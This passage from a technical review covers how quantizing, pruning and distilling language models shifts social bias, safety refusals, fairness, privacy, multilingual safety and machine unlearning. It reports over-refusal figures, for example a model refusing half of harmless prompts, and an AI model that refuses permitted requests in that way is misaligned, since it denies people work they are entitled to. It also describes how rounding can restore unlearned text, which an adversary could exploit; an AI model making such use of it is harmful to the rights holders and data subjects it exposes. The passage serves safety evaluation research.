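Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) report a similar pattern in quantized chat models in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They compared ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to 50 quantized versions of them on 13 tests of social bias, which ranged from multiple-choice questions to five-turn conversations.

When the aggregate score had not changed significantly, 21% of final replies on the conversation test still flipped between biased and unbiased. So did 13–14% of answers change on BBQ, which asks questions about social groups that the text doesn't answer. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of all aggregate scores had changed significantly, about as often toward less bias as toward more.

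The 21% probably overstates the effect of compression. A safety classifier labeled the conversations, and on two other tests with written replies, only 40–55% of the changes it reported were correct. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit builds flipped up to a tenth of the labels without any net shift. The BBQ figure is more reliable because BBQ can be scored without a judge.

The total number of biased answers can also stay stable while the numbers for different groups move in opposite directions. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers on BBQ fell by an average of 10.3% for short people and rose by an average of 7% for men. The largest changes in any single quantized version were a 14.1% decrease and an 18.6% increase. Hua and colleagues describe this range as occurring within one model, but in their detailed results the decrease comes from Qwen2.5 14B and the increase from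 Qwen2.5 0.5B.

Perplexity doesn't reveal changes in bias. A controlled experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 BBQ questions at five levels of precision. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by less than 3%, but the models gave new biased answers to 2.5–5.6% of the questions. At 3 bits, they gave stereotyped answers to 6–21% of the questions they had answered without bias. These percentages leave out answers that became less biased, so they are not net changes. However, the models chose "unknown", the unbiased answer, 17.4% less often at 3 bits, which suggests that the changes did not cancel out.

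### Safety, fairness and privacy in the same builds

*UniComp* allows a direct comparison between behaviors. It covers pruning, quantization and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. The scores below are percentages of the original model's score:

| Build | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 98 | 68 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 84 | 77 | 92 |
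| Llama 3.1 8B, half pruned with Wanda | 101 | 85 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | 93 | 103 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, half pruned with Wanda | 77 | 58 | 108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled with Low-Rank Clone | 72 | 124 | 95 |

Across all 17 builds, truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked general performance, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90, but safety did not (−0.04). The same calculation on the published scores gives correlations of 0.03 between safety and fairness and −0.17 between safety and privacy. Seventeen builds of two models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The safety score also combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and over-refusal, so opposite changes can cancel out. Even so, a developer couldn't have used the safety score to pick the builds that stayed fair.

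None of those builds gave safety extra weight. Al Hakim and colleagues did, and they also measured social bias. They compared their joint score for safety and bias with the rule from Q-resafe, which they used to find weights important for safety alone. With 20% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B kept at 16 bits, the results were:

| Build | Harmful replies, Do-Not-Answer | Harmful replies, HEx-PHI | Stereotyped choices, StereoSet (ideal 50%) | Bias score, Jigsaw (higher is better) |
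|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1% | 9.7% | 49.8% | 0.739 |
| AWQ | 6.0% | 9.0% | 50.4% | 0.732 |
| Protected by safety score | 3.4% | 9.3% | 49.4% | 0.730 |
| Protected by joint score | 4.8% | 6.7% | 49.8% | 0.743 |

The safety score gave the best result on Do-Not-Answer but was slightly worse than plain AWQ on both bias tests, while the joint score beat AWQ on all four. This pattern is consistent with an objective protecting only the behaviors it includes. But the differences in bias are tiny, and on StereoSet, with 2,122 questions, they are within sampling error. The two rules also calculate importance differently, so running the joint rule without its bias term would be a cleaner test. The joint score also reduced accuracy on SafetyBench to 73.8%, compared with 75.9% for AWQ.

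### What the calibration text protects

The calibration text can make an objective favor a behavior that the objective doesn't name. In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and measured how much worse the model predicted Wikipedia text and the solutions to math problems. They then ranked the layers by each kind of damage and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.08 for Llama 3 8B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the eight most important layers for Wikipedia text and the eight most important for math solutions had two layers in common, the number expected by chance.

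Which general text is used for calibration matters much less. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9995 between layer sensitivities computed on Wikipedia and on C4 web text, and *MXSens* (2026) found that swapping one for the other barely changed accuracy or perplexity. Trying another general text is therefore a poor way to check whether calibration neglects a particular behavior.

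Wang and colleagues also made 3.5-bit builds with different calibration mixtures:

| Model and calibration text | Math accuracy | Average of six other tasks | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, math only | 44.6% | 72.2% | 9.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, half of each | 46.2% | 72.7% | 8.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia only | 33.7% | 72.3% | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, math only | 80.6% | 73.0% | 10.01 |
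| Qwen2.5 7B, three quarters Wikipedia | 79.9% | 73.3% | 9.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wikipedia only | 71.9% | 72.6% | 9.42 |

Calibrating only on the target task hurts, as the paper concludes, but not by much. Compared with the best mixture, calibrating on math alone lowered the average over all seven tasks by 0.6 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen, and it gave Qwen its best math score. Calibrating on Wikipedia alone lowered the average by 2.1 and 1.8 points, respectively.

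The table also suggests that favoring one ability need not damage the rest. Replacing Wikipedia calibration text with math raised math accuracy by 9 to 11 points and barely changed results on the other six tasks. The main loss was in predicting Wikipedia text, where perplexity rose by 6–10%. Whatever the calibration text, these builds also gave math extra weight when assigning bits to layers.

*UniComp* found that reasoning problems helped substantially in pruning, raising a pruned Llama's accuracy on the same math test from 36.9% to 55%, but gave no significant benefit in quantization. The quantization result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because of the bit rate. At 4 bits, GPTQ had lowered Llama's accuracy on this test by only about five points and Qwen's by almost none, so there was little to recover.

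Experiments with safety prompts give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Calibrating Wanda on refused harmful requests made pruned models more resistant to adversarial suffixes, as described earlier. For harmful requests without such suffixes, the effect of the calibration text depended on the model in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The pruned Llama 2 complied with 17% of these requests whether it was calibrated on refusals or general instructions, while the pruned Llama 3 complied with 1% after calibration on refusals and 4% after calibration on general instructions. For quantization, the closest experiment is Tan and colleagues' Q-realign, in which calibrating on harmful requests alone ruined the model's general ability.

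Recovery training, which restores a model's abilities after pruning, depends on its data in the same way. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small models reduced refusal of unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training that included safety examples brought both rates back to about those levels, so it also restored the original's over-refusal. When an automatic planner chose the training data, it included no safety examples, and the resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

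### Harmful requests in other languages

Most safety prompts are in English, and a compressed model can keep refusing harmful requests in English while refusing fewer in other languages. Al Hakim and colleagues found that a 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 7B replied safely to 87% of harmful requests in English, the same as the original. In Korean the share fell from 81% to 74%, and in Arabic from 81% to 72%. Some of the drop may come from irrelevant replies rather than harmful ones, since the study counted irrelevant replies separately.

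When 60% of the weights were protected based on English prompts, all three models in the study gave more safe replies in Korean and Arabic than the original models did. This is the best evidence here that protecting one behavior can help a related one, although it is less surprising with so many of the weights protected.

Compression can also reduce general knowledge more in other languages than in English. *UniComp* reports that GPTQ left Llama's score on an English knowledge test at 61.4% but lowered its average on a similar test in 14 languages from 56.0% to 49.3%. Qwen lost only about one point. The paper lists groups of AI agents working together among the areas it doesn't yet cover.

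### Forgotten material that returns

Machine unlearning trains a model to stop reproducing particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that rounding can bring the material back. They gave models the beginnings of passages from the Harry Potter novels and scored how closely the continuations matched the books:

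| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After negative preference optimization | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Both unlearning methods make the unwanted text less probable, and the versions in the table also penalize changes in the model's predictions on text it should retain. Across all the methods designed to preserve general ability, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. The model that was never trained on the novels gained no knowledge of them from rounding, so unlearning had evidently suppressed the text without removing it.

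Zhang and colleagues attribute the return to how little the weights changed. If the largest weight in a group is 200, their formula gives 4-bit steps that are 25 wide. Every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero, and a small change, like the one from 5.0 to 5.3 in the earlier example, usually disappears. At 8 bits the steps are about 1.6 wide. If the weights are spread evenly between steps, a change of 0.5 alters about 2% of the stored values at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits.

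This explanation is probably incomplete because, as described earlier, rounding can preserve small updates on average while adding noise that obscures them. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) suggests that this noise matters because standard unlearning leaves the model at a narrow minimum of the loss that measures forgetting, where a small disturbance can undo the unlearning. A training method that widened this minimum reduced how much unlearned knowledge returned when the model was quantized to 4 bits.

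GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding. On a similar test with news articles, the match with the original text after gradient ascent rose from 14.1 to between 33 and 34 with all three methods. GPTQ and AWQ minimize errors on general text, where the return of a few forgotten passages adds little to the error. Giving refusal extra weight wouldn't necessarily help either, since a model can recite a novel while still refusing harmful requests.

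Changing the unlearning method can help knowledge stay removed after rounding. When Zhang and colleagues made larger updates to a few selected modules, the match at 4 bits after negative preference optimization fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 50.4 to 34.9. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) likewise concentrates the changes in selected layers, so that more of the changes cross a rounding boundary. *KUDA* (2026) removed hazardous knowledge that did not consistently return at 4 bits, with some loss of general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) retested several older methods. After rounding, all four measures of remaining knowledge fell with RMU, but one rose from 0 to 71 with SimNPO. An adversary can also exploit rounding, and a measure of average damage gives no guarantee against that.

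### Naming more behaviors

Supporters of a weighted objective can accept these results and reply that the objective should cover more. With a sensitivity matrix H_k for each behavior, the total becomes

H = H_general + Σ λ_k H_k.

If ten behaviors each depend on a different 1% of the weights, protecting all ten raises the squared error elsewhere by about 60%, as in the table at the start of this section. The increase is smaller if those sets of weights overlap. The list of behaviors would also have to include over-refusal, since a build can keep refusing harmful requests by refusing more of everything, as the 4-bit Llama build did with jailbreak-style prompts.

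Some experiments have combined two goals at once. Al Hakim and colleagues' joint score covers safety and bias. Wang and colleagues' results show that adding a second goal does not necessarily weaken the first. They assigned bits to Llama's layers based on both math and the prediction of Wikipedia text, which improved math accuracy (46.2%, compared with 43.4% when the assignment was based on math alone) as well as perplexity (8.72, compared with 8.99).

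Minimizing the sum of the losses can still select a build with a serious loss in one behavior because it does slightly better on several others. Suppose one build has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 on three behaviors and another has 0.4 on each. The first build has the lower sum, 0.9 compared with 1.2. Minimizing the largest loss, as in the worst-case distortion described earlier, would select the second. Both joint methods above use sums, so they don't test this alternative.

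Even the worst-case objective covers only the behaviors on its list. To test whether a broad list also protects behaviors that are not on it, one could leave out a behavior such as privacy, compress the model, and measure the damage to that behavior. One would then compare this with the damage in a model compressed to the same size by minimizing KL divergence on ordinary text.
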